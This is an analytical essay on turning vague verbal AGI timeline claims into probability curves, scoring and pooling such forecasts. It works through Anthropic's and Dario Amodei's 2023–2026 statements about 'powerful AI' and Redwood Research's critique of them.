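Tetlock and colleagues' long-range study gives some reason to think that skill can last longer. In forecasts from 1988 and 1997, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, though not at predicting changes of borders. However, the researchers chose slow-moving subjects on which forecasters had a reasonable chance of success, requiring that change occur in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. They also warn of small samples, a flawed probability scale and forecasters who had little time to think.

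AGI has no such base rate, because it has never happened. Most public claims about AGI also define the milestone loosely, whereas the tournament's organizers wrote questions that a judge could settle. Open Philanthropy found that imprecise wording makes many old long-range forecasts difficult to score, so there is little evidence on how finely anyone can judge long-range questions. People are unlikely to be able to make finer distinctions about AGI in 2035 than about an election in three months. Steps of ten percentage points are probably the finest that most AGI forecasts can support, though this figure is itself a guess.

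### Keeping several curves

A vague statement can be represented by a set of curves instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes an approach in which a set of probability functions represents a person's belief, like a "credal committee" whose members each hold one precise opinion. An event's range runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any member gives it. Another introduction, also titled *Imprecise Probabilities*, calls these bounds the lower and upper envelopes.

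For the invented speaker, the largest reasonable set contains every arrival curve that passes through both points. These curves all give a 50% probability of arrival by year three, but their probabilities of arrival by year five range from 50% to 90%.

A set this permissive handles new evidence badly. Suppose every member of the set gives a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by year three, and the first year passes without it. A member that had put nothing on the first year still gives 50% by year three, while one that had put the whole 50% on the first year now gives zero. After one uneventful year, the set's answers range from 0% to 50%. Lyon (2017) discusses a related objection to such sets, the *inductive learning problem*, which is that evidence may never narrow a set that includes enough extreme opinions.

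Removing the strangest curves and keeping only the lognormal, Weibull and gamma would narrow the range to 31–38% after the same year. But choosing which curves to keep is a judgment about the speaker, and using only three convenient formulas can make the range too narrow. A reasonable compromise is to keep several smooth families and vary the stated probabilities to allow for rounding. If the "even chance" could be 45–55% and the "90%" could be 85–95%, the lognormal and Weibull curves together give 58–73% by year five. The ends of that range aren't exact either, so it is better to report it as roughly 60–75%.

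A single curve is still useful for some purposes. Adamczewski says that the raw answers may be better for one survey question, but that comparing waves of the survey, or combining questions about different years, requires full curves. A decision may also require a single curve, depending on where its threshold lies.

### When the vagueness matters

Suppose a government agency is considering a retraining program for remote workers. The program saves $100 million if AI can do every remote job within five years, and nothing otherwise. If the program costs $40 million, it is worth running when the probability of this exceeds 40%. If it costs $65 million, the threshold is 65%. For simplicity, the agency adopts the invented speaker's beliefs.

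| Assumptions | Probability by year five | Run it at 40%? | Run it at 65%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two claims, taken exactly | 50–90% | yes | unclear |
| The two claims, with rounding | 45–95% | yes | unclear |
| Lognormal and Weibull, with rounding | 58–73% | yes | unclear |
| Lognormal only | 66% | yes | yes |
| Weibull only | 64% | yes | no |

Even the vaguest reading of the statement gives a probability above the 40% threshold, so the agency doesn't need a curve for this decision. It would be a mistake to delay the program because the speaker was imprecise.

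If the program breaks even at a probability of 65%, the choice of formula determines whether to run it, although the speaker never mentioned year five. Averaging the two curves doesn't help, because it gives almost exactly 65%. If the speaker's real probability is close to 65%, running the program is worth about the same as not running it. But at 50%, running it loses $15 million on average, and at 90%, not running it forgoes $25 million.

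The best solution is to ask the speaker whether the chance within five years is above 65%. If that's impossible, the agency could choose the option with the smaller worst-case loss, which is to run the program. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists choosing a plan to minimize regret rather than maximize impact as a common error. An agency that agrees will need a single probability, which it can get from a single curve or a weighted average of several. It should then record that a change of one or two percentage points would reverse the decision.

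### Broad timelines

Ord thinks most people should have *broad* timelines, meaning a distribution spread over many years, rather than short or long ones. He argues that when well-informed people disagree this much, a narrow distribution requires near-certainty that many of them are wrong. Many of those people have broad distributions themselves. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his middle 80% runs from 3 to 100 years away. He imagines a policymaker who sees Kokotajlo's distribution and concludes that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". Ord admits this conclusion undersells the distribution, but prefers it to "4 years", which most people would hear as three to five.

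A broad distribution can still give fairly definite probabilities. Ord is very unsure when transformative AI will arrive, but he puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about 1 in 5, which is below both of the agency's thresholds. The invented speaker's claims allow any probability from 50% to 90% for the same period. Ord also rejects uncertainty as an excuse for picking a convenient date or for waiting. In a later interview with Wiblin, he kept his median of 2038 and said "we don't know", but couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

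Ord concludes that people working on AI risk probably undervalue projects that take five years or more to produce results. On his numbers, a book that needs five years has a 1-in-5 chance of coming too late, so it keeps 80% of its expected value. A reader who replied to the essay accepts broad distributions but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. The reader gives full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years, and argues that work aimed at early arrival has more leverage and usually remains useful if AI comes late. If 50% were the right figure for Ord's milestone, the book would keep only half of its expected value. So people who agree that distributions should be broad can still disagree about how likely early arrival is, and that is part of the dispute here.

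Another objection is to the milestone, transformative AI, which Ord describes by examples: AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, that has made half of people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the pace of technological progress. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's essay thinks these could happen years apart and would need three distributions. In reply to a similar complaint, Ord said that a precise definition has its own problems. For example, someone forecasting when 99% of remote jobs will be automated has to worry about the last few jobs, and then estimate how that date relates to the one that matters, such as the deadline for making AI safe. That is a fair defense of using a loose milestone for planning, but a loose milestone also makes the forecast harder to check.

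Ord's argument from disagreement is persuasive against very narrow distributions, but it doesn't determine how broad a distribution should be. It is also advice about what to believe, so it gives an analyst no reason to widen someone else's stated range.

### Reporting a converted claim

A converted claim should appear with the speaker's own words, the assumptions behind the conversion and a range. For the invented speaker, that could be:

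> Asked when AI will be able to do every remote job, the speaker said "an even chance within three years, 90% within fifteen". Taken exactly, this implies a 50–90% chance within five years. If the probability rises smoothly and the speaker was rounding, the chance is roughly 60–75%. (Lognormal and Weibull curves, with five points of rounding either way.)

The quotation lets readers disagree with the interpretation, and it should appear with the date of the statement. For a claim in words, the assumptions should include the range assigned to the likelihood word, such as 60–85% for "probably". Dates beyond the last one the speaker mentioned are best left out.

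Rounding the results rarely does harm. Adamczewski says his own survey dates of 2048 and 2103 could be rounded to 2050 and 2100 "without losing anything of value". Probabilities can be rounded to the nearest five or ten percentage points, unless a decision threshold is nearby.

Some audiences won't want a distribution. One reader told Ord that it would take an hour to explain one to most of his friends. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters consider arrival possible before 2030 and probable before 2040. The same pattern can summarize one person's view. The invented speaker thinks AI is as likely as not to do every remote job within three years, and very likely to do so within fifteen.

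## From a speaker's belief to a forecast worth relying on

A curve can match everything a speaker said and follow the rules of probability, yet still be a bad guide to when AI will arrive. Suppose a second speaker says "an even chance within ten years, 90% within fifty", which stretches the invented speaker's curve over 3.3 times as many years. The two speakers are equally coherent, so an investor or minister deciding how far to trust each of them needs evidence from outside the curves. The main evidence is how earlier forecasts by the same speaker, or by similar people, turned out.

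### How little one miss says

Suppose a speaker gives a milestone a 50% chance by the end of the year, and the year ends without it. If the speaker is calibrated, the chance of this miss was 50%. If the speaker is overconfident, and events they rate at 50% happen 30% of the time, the chance was 70%. The miss therefore favors overconfidence by a ratio of $0.7/0.5 = 1.4$. A listener who initially thought the two equally likely should now put only 58% on overconfidence. Reaching 95% would take nine independent misses in a row. A single hit would more than cancel one miss, since it favors calibration by $0.5/0.3 = 1.67$.

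A failed 90% claim is stronger evidence about whether a speaker is overconfident. If an overconfident speaker's 90% claims come true 60% of the time, a miss is four times as likely from that speaker as from a calibrated one. A listener who thought the speaker equally likely to be either would then be 80% sure that the speaker is overconfident.

So a missed date means little until we know the probability that went with it. The LessWrong writer jessicata collects AI predictions every year and checks the old ones. One prediction for 2025 came from Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open problems in mathematics. None did, but a calibrated speaker is wrong on 40% of the claims they give a 60% chance. Another forecaster wrote that the AI agent Manus, given six more months of improvement, "will replace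 50% of all white collar jobs". If "will" meant a probability of 90% or more, that miss is stronger evidence of poor calibration than McLau's.

Luck can affect longer track records too. Metaculus analyzed 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI and found that its community's forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.207. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, and lower is better. In a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

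### Scoring a whole curve

The Brier score grades a probability for one date. Two other scores grade the entire arrival curve. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for every date, and the *logarithmic score* depends on how much probability the speaker put near the date the milestone arrived. Lower is better for both, and both are *proper*, which means speakers get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

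For AGI the arrival date is still unknown, so any score has to work with a cutoff. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, set out versions that do, for uses such as forecasting when a river will flood. If the milestone arrives at time $t$ and scoring stops at time $\tau$, the CRPS becomes

$$\int_0^{\tau} \big(\mathbb{1}\{s \ge t\} - F(s)\big)^2\, ds,$$

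where $\mathbb{1}\{s \ge t\}$ is 0 before arrival and 1 afterwards. The log score is $-\ln f(t)$ if the milestone arrives before the cutoff, where $f$ is the slope of the arrival curve, and $-\ln(1 - F(\tau))$ if it doesn't.

The table scores the two speakers after five years, using a lognormal curve for each.

| What happened | Log score, "three years" | Log score, "ten years" | CRPS, "three years" | CRPS, "ten years" |
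|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrival in five years | 1.07 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| Arrival after two years | 1.89 | 2.66 | 0.76 | 1.94 |

The gap between two log scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so we can use it in the same kind of calculation we used for a single miss. Five years without arrival give a gap of 0.73, so the likelihood ratio is $e^{0.73} \approx 2.1$, or about two to one in favor of the ten-year speaker.

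The two scores can disagree. Suppose a speaker spreads half of their probability evenly over the next three years and half over years 15 to 18, with nothing in between. If the milestone arrives in year nine, which the speaker had ruled out, the CRPS is 3.5. If it arrives halfway through the first period, the CRPS is 3.9, which is worse. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) criticizes the CRPS for giving better scores to outcomes near the median, however little probability the forecaster put there, and recommends always including the log score. The log score for year nine would be infinitely bad, though this severity also means that one careless zero can ruin a long record. A Metaculus researcher thinks scores like the log score are more appealing in theory but probably add noise in practice. For AI timelines, it seems sensible to calculate both and look into any case where they rank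 speakers differently.

Scoring only the AI milestones that have already arrived would reward whoever expects every milestone soon. Taggart and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulation in which five forecasters predict when each of 10,000 products will fail. One forecaster has the best information and uses it correctly. Another has the same information but always predicts failure too early. After four months, about 21% of the products have failed, and if only those count, the forecaster who is always early gets the better score.

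A subtler mistake is to use the full CRPS for milestones that have arrived and a shortened one for the rest. *Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed such a score and called it proper, but in Taggart and colleagues' simulation it also ranks the early forecaster first. They also prove that no score of this kind can fairly grade forecasts of the mean arrival time when there is a cutoff, although quantiles such as the median can be graded fairly.

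The cutoff also makes it possible to score forecasts that put some probability on "never". According to *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017), the ordinary CRPS is strictly proper only for distributions with a finite mean, and any probability on "never" makes the mean infinite or undefined. With a cutoff, a score computed in 2030 treats "after 2040" and "never" the same. Forecasts made in different years have also been running for different lengths of time, so their cutoffs differ. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and Duchateau, 2026) extends the approach to cutoffs that vary from case to case.

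### Public statements run early

Most speakers have too few resolved forecasts to score, so the next best evidence is how similar people have done. AI Impacts compared the public predictions in its dataset with surveys of roughly similar people. In three of seven comparisons, the survey's median was later, by 7, 11 and 23 years. In three others, it fell within the range of the public statements, and in one it was two years earlier. AI Impacts puts the gap "on the order of a decade", but only as a ballpark figure. The largest difference is based on very few statements, and one set of interviews appears on both sides of the comparison.

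Volunteered predictions are probably earlier than survey answers because of selection. Survey organizers ask everyone on a list, while people who volunteer a prediction tend to have something exciting to say or an agenda to promote. The true gap may be wider than the measured one, because the year given in a public statement is often later than the speaker's median.

This comparison shows that public statements are an unrepresentative sample of opinion. It can't show that they are wrong, since none of the dates for human-level AI had been tested, so checking accuracy requires shorter-term forecasts. Most of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata evaluated had overestimated AI's progress, though jessicata points out that the same selection effect applies, because people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI.

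### Panels have run late, but not always

Panels answering questions chosen by the organizers have often made the opposite mistake, expecting progress later than it came. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a LEAP survey from late 2025 about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader objected that this meant solving only five of the section's 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three. With so few problems the measure is very coarse, but the panel's date for a 33% score was still about five years too late.

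AI nearly reached another of the panel's forecasts while the survey was still open. In the April and May 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task, measured in expert working time, AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Three days before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

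An older tournament has had more time to resolve. In 2022 the Institute asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity and related trends, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions with known answers. Four of the outcomes concerned AI:

| Outcome that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
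|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these were four independent events, the outcomes would favor the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to one. But all four depended on the same rapid progress in AI. If they count as a single event, the ratio is between two and four to one. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

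Two other scored surveys found no consistent lateness. Levermore (2023) checked 32 narrow tasks from AI Impacts' 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, such as transcribing speech as well as a person. By his estimate, the researchers had expected about nine to be feasible by early 2023, and ten were. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. The score was worse, at about 0.27, when he recalculated it as if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 as if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. So on average their timing needed no correction of that size in either direction. Levermore judged some outcomes subjectively and rounded the probabilities down.

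Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 forecasters, half of whom expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts were nearly exact for two of five benchmarks, one in machine learning research and one in advanced mathematics. They were too low for cybersecurity tasks (62% against an actual 82%) and too high for one set of programming problems (88% against 81%). The forecasters also expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

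A good record on such questions may not carry over to AGI. In Epoch AI's data, people who expected full automation by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores and disagree by decades about AGI, because one of them thinks the scores are weak evidence of how well AI can do real work. Similarly, short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks.

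### Experts and non-experts

Armstrong and Sotala's withdrawn finding that experts and non-experts make similar predictions about AI doesn't help decide whether to trust experts more, because it rested on a spreadsheet error. Their data had no column for expertise, only one for how each person had arrived at the prediction, with eight possible entries, including "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Sotala later suggested that the analysis had apparently treated the 62 predictions marked "expert authority" as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others were therefore in both groups. An expert who gave reasons could count as a non-expert, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted as an AI expert.

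In Armstrong's replacement analysis, which sorts people by field, 54% of researchers working specifically on AGI put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of people outside both fields and futurism. In AI Impacts' edited data, the median prediction made since 2000 was 2033 among 13 AGI researchers and 2051 among 16 other AI researchers. Both samples are small, and the difference doesn't show which group is right. AGI researchers may know more, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it.

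### Correcting the curve

When forecasts resolve often, past errors can show how to correct new ones. A bureau that forecasts floods every day can learn how late its stated medians tend to be and adjust new ones to match. Nobody has a comparable record for AGI, so any correction is an assumption. The best an analyst can do is try several corrections and check whether they change the result.

The simplest correction is to stretch time. If similar speakers have been too early by a factor of 1.5, $F(t)$ becomes $F(t/1.5)$. Another is to divide the speaker's log odds by a factor $k$, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows is exactly right if the speaker exaggerates log odds by that factor. With $k = 2$, the invented speaker's 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1).

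| Correction to the lognormal curve | By year 1 | By year 5 | By year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 66% | 90% |
| 1.5 times later | 12% | 53% | 83% |
| 1.5 times sooner | 29% | 77% | 95% |
| Log odds halved | 33% | 58% | 75% |

Halving the log odds leaves the median at three years, so it can't correct the forecasts of a speaker who is always early. It also raises the probability for the first year, which few people would want to do to a company head's optimistic forecast. Shrinking the log odds in this way suits a speaker who is too certain but whose dates are about right on average. If the dates tend to be early or late, stretching is more suitable.

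The ten-year difference in AI Impacts' comparison shouldn't be added to a short forecast, because it came from statements made years ago whose typical dates lay between 2030 and 2062. Adding ten years to a forecast of "three years" would more than quadruple the wait.

### Pooling several forecasts

Combining forecasts usually helps more than correcting any one of them. In the 2022 tournament, the median of all participants' answers was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but no more accurate than extending the current trend.

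There are three common ways to combine probabilities for the same date. One can average them, take their median, or take the *geometric mean of odds*, which converts each probability $p$ to odds of $p/(1-p)$, multiplies the $n$ odds together, takes the $n$th root and converts back. Tom Adamczewski's analysis for AI Impacts compares two of these methods with a pair of examples:

| Two forecasts | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
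|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

When one forecaster's probability drops from 1% to 0.1%, the average hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by two thirds. This sensitivity is an advantage if the forecaster can really tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, and a weakness if the 0.1% is just a show of confidence.

The odds method fails when anyone gives a probability of 0% or 100%. A probability of 0% means odds of zero, and because the method multiplies everyone's odds together, one such answer makes the pooled probability zero whatever the others said. An answer of 100% means infinite odds and makes the pooled probability 100%. If one person says 0% and another says 100%, the result is undefined. Adamczewski couldn't use the method on the survey of AI researchers because, for nearly every year, many of the fitted curves gave probabilities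 indistinguishable from 0 or 1.

Replacing the extreme answers with milder ones avoids the failure but makes the result depend on the replacement. Suppose nine people say 50% and one says 0%. The pooled probability is 39% if the zero becomes 1%, 33% if it becomes 0.1%, and 20% if it becomes one in a million. The average is 45% in all three cases. On the survey data, Adamczewski found that the average roughly matched the odds method when answers below 10% were raised to 10% and answers above 90% were lowered to 90%. He considers this adjustment extreme because the survey itself asked for dates at 10% and 90%.

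Another complication with using the odds method for arrival curves is that the result depends on how the analyst divides up the future. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) combines two forecasts over three outcomes, (60%, 36%, 4%) and (75%, 5%, 20%), by taking the geometric mean for each outcome and rescaling, which gives 75%, 15% and 10%. If the outcomes are arrival this decade, arrival next decade, and later or never, the pooled chance for this decade is 75%. But if the only outcomes are arrival this decade or not, pooling 60% and 75% gives 68%. Averaging the two probabilities gives 67.5% in both cases.

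Adamczewski chose the median for his headline result because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities at each year or years at each probability. He has "very low" confidence that it is better than the average. Averaging the years gives an unusable result. When the survey asked for the year with a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, the median answer was 70 years away and the mean was about 784,000 years away. But the median is unstable when opinion splits into opposing groups, as it did on that question for dates around 2080 to 2100. If 51 people say 5% and 49 say 95%, the median is 5%. If two of the 51 switch to 95%, the median jumps to 95%, while the average only rises from 49% to 51%.

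For a mixed group of public speakers, the average of their forecasts is probably the safest choice, reported with the spread of opinion. *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that the average's calibration depends on how many forecasts there are, how overconfident each one is, and how far apart their centers are. Averaging curves with different centers produces a wider curve, which compensates for overconfident speakers but is too cautious when the speakers are well calibrated.

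### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose two analysts each give a milestone a 50% chance, and each then finds evidence that raises the estimate to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If their evidence is independent, someone who has both pieces should multiply the odds, which gives 49 to 9, or 84%. If they both read the same report, the combined estimate should stay at 70%. *Every pooling rule has its world* proves that taking the geometric mean of the odds is exactly right when forecasts repeat the same evidence, and multiplying them is right when the evidence is separate.

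This is why some forecasters *extremize*, or push a pooled probability away from 50%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that when people hold different information, a small push is more likely to help than to hurt. One version of Metaculus's forecasts extremizes and gives more weight to people with good records. It improved the Brier score from 0.207 to 0.182 on yes/no questions about AI. On questions about dates and other quantities, it did slightly worse than the plain community forecast, partly because the community was already overconfident on the questions it got most wrong. AGI timing is a question about dates, and public speakers on AGI mostly cite the same few trends, so there is little reason to extremize their pooled curve.

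Repetition by one speaker is easier to fix. Suppose an executive gives 80% in four interviews and three other people give 20% each. Averaging the seven statements gives 54%, and averaging the four people gives 35%. An analyst should keep each speaker's latest statement and use the older ones only to check consistency. If several people rely on the same source, the analyst should pool their forecasts first and count the result as one forecast. An analyst who stretches a speaker's curve because earlier forecasts failed, and then also gives the speaker less weight for those failures, counts them twice.

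These choices can change a decision. The agency's $40 million retraining program was worth funding only if the probability within five years was above 40%, and the invented speaker's beliefs put it well above that. Suppose the agency now makes its own forecast. It stretches the speaker's curve by a factor of 1.5, which gives 53%, and finds a second analyst with separate sources who says 20%. The average is 37%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 35%. Both are below 40%, so the program is no longer worth funding.

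## A full example: Anthropic's statements on powerful AI, 2023 to 2026

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said there was a 90% chance that a very advanced form of AI would arrive within ten years. He also had a "50/50" hunch that it would take only one to three. These estimates are close to the invented speaker's, so the same methods apply. But most of the earlier statements that Amodei and Anthropic had made about AI timing since 2023 contain no probabilities. They also refer to different milestones, and some are much firmer about dates than others.

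### Collecting the words

The main milestone is "powerful AI", which Amodei described in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do whatever a person can do through a computer, works on its own for hours, days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could come "as early as 2026" but might also "take much longer".

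Amodei's 2023 forecast of two to three years was about something much weaker. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed him that year, interviewed him again in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Patel recalled that Amodei had expected systems that would be hard to tell apart from "a generally well-educated human" over an hour's conversation, and thought he had been right.

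In March 2025 Anthropic made three statements of very different strength about when powerful AI would arrive. In its submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and that it "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. In a blog post about the submission, the company wrote that "we expect" powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027". It attributed this forecast to Amodei's essay, which had given 2026 only as an early possibility.

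In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about the risks of AI, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away" or "considerably further out". He then assumed "a decent chance" that it would arrive in one to two years and "a very strong chance" that it would arrive in the next few.

| Date | Key words | Milestone | Kind of statement | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
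| 2023 | two to three years | passing for an educated person in an hour's conversation | forecast | at least 50% by 2026, on a separate curve |
| October 2024 | "as early as 2026" | powerful AI | possibility | $0 < F(2026) < 0.5$ |
| March 2025, submission | "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027 | powerful AI | possibility | $F(2027) > 0$ |
| March 2025, submission | "will be built during this Administration" | powerful AI | forecast, in advice to a government | $F$ of about 0.8 or more by January 2029 |
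| March 2025, blog post | "we expect", late 2026 or early 2027 | powerful AI | forecast | $F$ of 0.5–0.9 by mid-2027 |
| March 2025, interview | "three to six months" | AI writing 90% of code | forecast | a separate curve |
| January 2026 | "decent chance" in 1–2 years, "very strong chance" in the next few | powerful AI | warning with a hedged forecast | $F$ of 0.25–0.6 by January 2028, 0.8–0.95 by about 2030 |
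| February 2026 | 90% in ten years, "50/50" for one to two or one to three | powerful AI | forecast | $F$ of 0.9–0.99 by February 2036, median probably in 2028 or early 2029 |

The range for "decent chance" is a guess, since the phrase is about as vague as the "fair chance" that misled President Kennedy.

Some of the hedges disappeared when others repeated these claims. Fortune (2026) stayed close to the January essay, reporting that powerful AI might appear "as soon as the next one to two years". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Amodei's "strong belief" that it would be here within a year or two. Someone working from that report would probably record about 85% by January 2028, although Amodei had claimed only a decent chance. Amodei also dropped a hedge when he told Patel that the 2024 essay "said we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027", which turns an earliest date into a prediction.

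Amodei also wrote in the January essay that if the exponential trend in AI progress continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years at most. He called it "not certain" that the trend will continue. Taken literally, this conditional forecast implies that AI is at least as likely to reach that level within a few years as the trend is to continue, but he gave no probability for either.

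### What would count as powerful AI

"We expect" is the firmest claim about a near date, but Anthropic didn't explain how anyone could tell whether it had come true. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in November 2025 by an AI safety research group, tried to make it testable. It inferred from Amodei's description that powerful AI should be able to do, with little or no human help:

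- AI research and development, at least about as fast as people would do it
- the remote part of scientific research at any given company or lab, in most of the relevant fields
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

There might not be enough computing power to do all of this work at once. Redwood Research would consider the forecast clearly false if AI is obviously incapable of these things by the start of July 2027. This generously takes "early 2027" to mean the first half of the year. Redwood treats automated AI research as the minimum, partly because employees of AI companies should be able to judge it fairly easily. Outsiders might have to wait longer to judge it, since a company can keep its best system private.

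Amodei's own test is looser. He told Patel that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know it. He also said it clearly didn't exist in February 2026, so there is no dispute that the milestone hadn't arrived by then.

Anthropic hadn't attached a probability to "we expect" either. Redwood Research thought the phrase sounded like more than 50%. Amodei or the company had also used "could" and "pretty well on track" elsewhere, which Redwood thought sounded more like a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%. Redwood assumed about 50% for the forecast as a whole. That is a little below the 55–90% recorded earlier for "expect", which seems fair for a speaker who also used weaker words.

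It read "will be built during this Administration" as perhaps 80%. With a constant hazard from March 2025, 80% by January 2029 would mean 62% by July 2027. But the hazard could rise sharply in 2028, and Redwood Research accepts that the company might have meant only 25% by early 2027. The three wordings from March 2025 are consistent with one another, because a curve that gives 55% by mid-2027 and 85% by January 2029 satisfies all of them.

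#### Why Redwood Research said 6%

Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at only about 6%. To see what would have to happen first, it worked backward from powerful AI in March 2027, compressing 27 months of the events in *AI 2027* into 17. On that schedule, AI would make research engineers 1.8 times as productive by March 2026, almost three times by June and five times by September. It would fully automate research engineering by December 2026 and the rest of AI research by February 2027.

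Existing trends pointed to much slower progress. METR's measurements suggested that by the end of 2026, AI would complete three-hour software tasks about 80% of the time, which is far from replacing a company's engineers. Redwood Research also expected the last few skills to be hard to automate, and thought powerful AI might come one to four years after automated engineering. Redwood's own forecast for December 2026 was roughly what the compressed schedule predicted for March 2026.

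Progress has since been faster than that trend. The Mythos preview passed three hours more than seven months early, and METR's November estimate for Anthropic, taken at face value, means that AI alone was speeding up progress by about 80%. Redwood Research had guessed that engineers working ten times as fast might speed up progress by only about 70%, and gave that tenfold engineering speedup a 15% chance by the end of 2026. METR's estimate is very uncertain, but the 6% now looks low.

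### A curve for the February 2026 claims

The February interview has the clearest numbers. Amodei first told Patel that he was at 90% for powerful AI within ten years, but later called this a strong view, "99%, 95%". At 90%, the chance of a longer wait is ten times what it is at 99%.

He attributed about half of the missing 10% to shocks that could delay AI by a decade, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. The other half reflects his doubt about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

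For the near term, Amodei had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, "maybe more like one to three". His much higher probability for ten years suggests that he meant 50% as an actual probability and not as "don't know". It could still mean that the median is two years, that the median is three years, or that half of the probability lies between one and three years. On the last reading, dividing the other half by the usual split for spoken ranges would give 17% by year one and 67% by year three.

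The table fits each reading, counting from mid-February 2026.

| Reading | By July 2027 | By January 20, 2029 | By the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in two years, 90% in ten (lognormal) | 38% | 62% | 70% |
| 50% in two years, 90% in ten (Weibull) | 41% | 60% | 68% |
| 50% in three years, 90% in ten (lognormal) | 20% | 49% | 61% |
| 50% in three years, 90% in ten (Weibull) | 27% | 49% | 59% |
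| 50% in three years, 95% in ten (lognormal) | 14% | 49% | 64% |
| Half of the probability between years one and three (lognormal) | 29% | 66% | 78% |
| 50% in two years, 85% in four, the last 10% after year ten (lognormal) | 24% | 75% | 84% |

The bottom row uses more of what Amodei said. A smooth curve through 50% and 90% spreads the late probability over many years, but he described the last 10% as a few specific ways for things to go wrong. He also told Patel that he had "very high conviction" of getting there within a few years, which agrees with the "very strong chance" in his January essay. The row represents this as 85% within four years. The curve rises steeply until about 2030 and then almost levels off just below 90%. It is probably the closest to his view, although the 85% and the four years are both guesses.

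A fair summary would be:

In February 2026, Amodei gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving within ten years and had a "50/50" hunch that it would arrive in one to two years, maybe one to three. These statements imply roughly a 15–40% chance by July 2027 and 60–85% by the end of 2029, depending on how we interpret the hunch and how quickly we assume the probability rises.

So even on the most aggressive of these readings, Amodei gave a less than 50% chance that Anthropic's "early 2027" prediction would come true by Redwood Research's test date.

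#### Does the interview contradict itself?

Amodei found it hard to see how AI could fail to bring in trillions of dollars of revenue before 2030. If that means a probability of 85%, and the revenue depends on powerful AI, then the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2029 must be at least 85%. Most curves in the table are well below 85% at that date, and only the steep one comes close.

But the revenue may not depend on it, since Amodei also told Patel that current methods are enough to generate trillions even if some gaps in AI's abilities remain. In that case, the probabilities don't conflict. Someone who read only one part of the long transcript could easily have recorded a contradiction.

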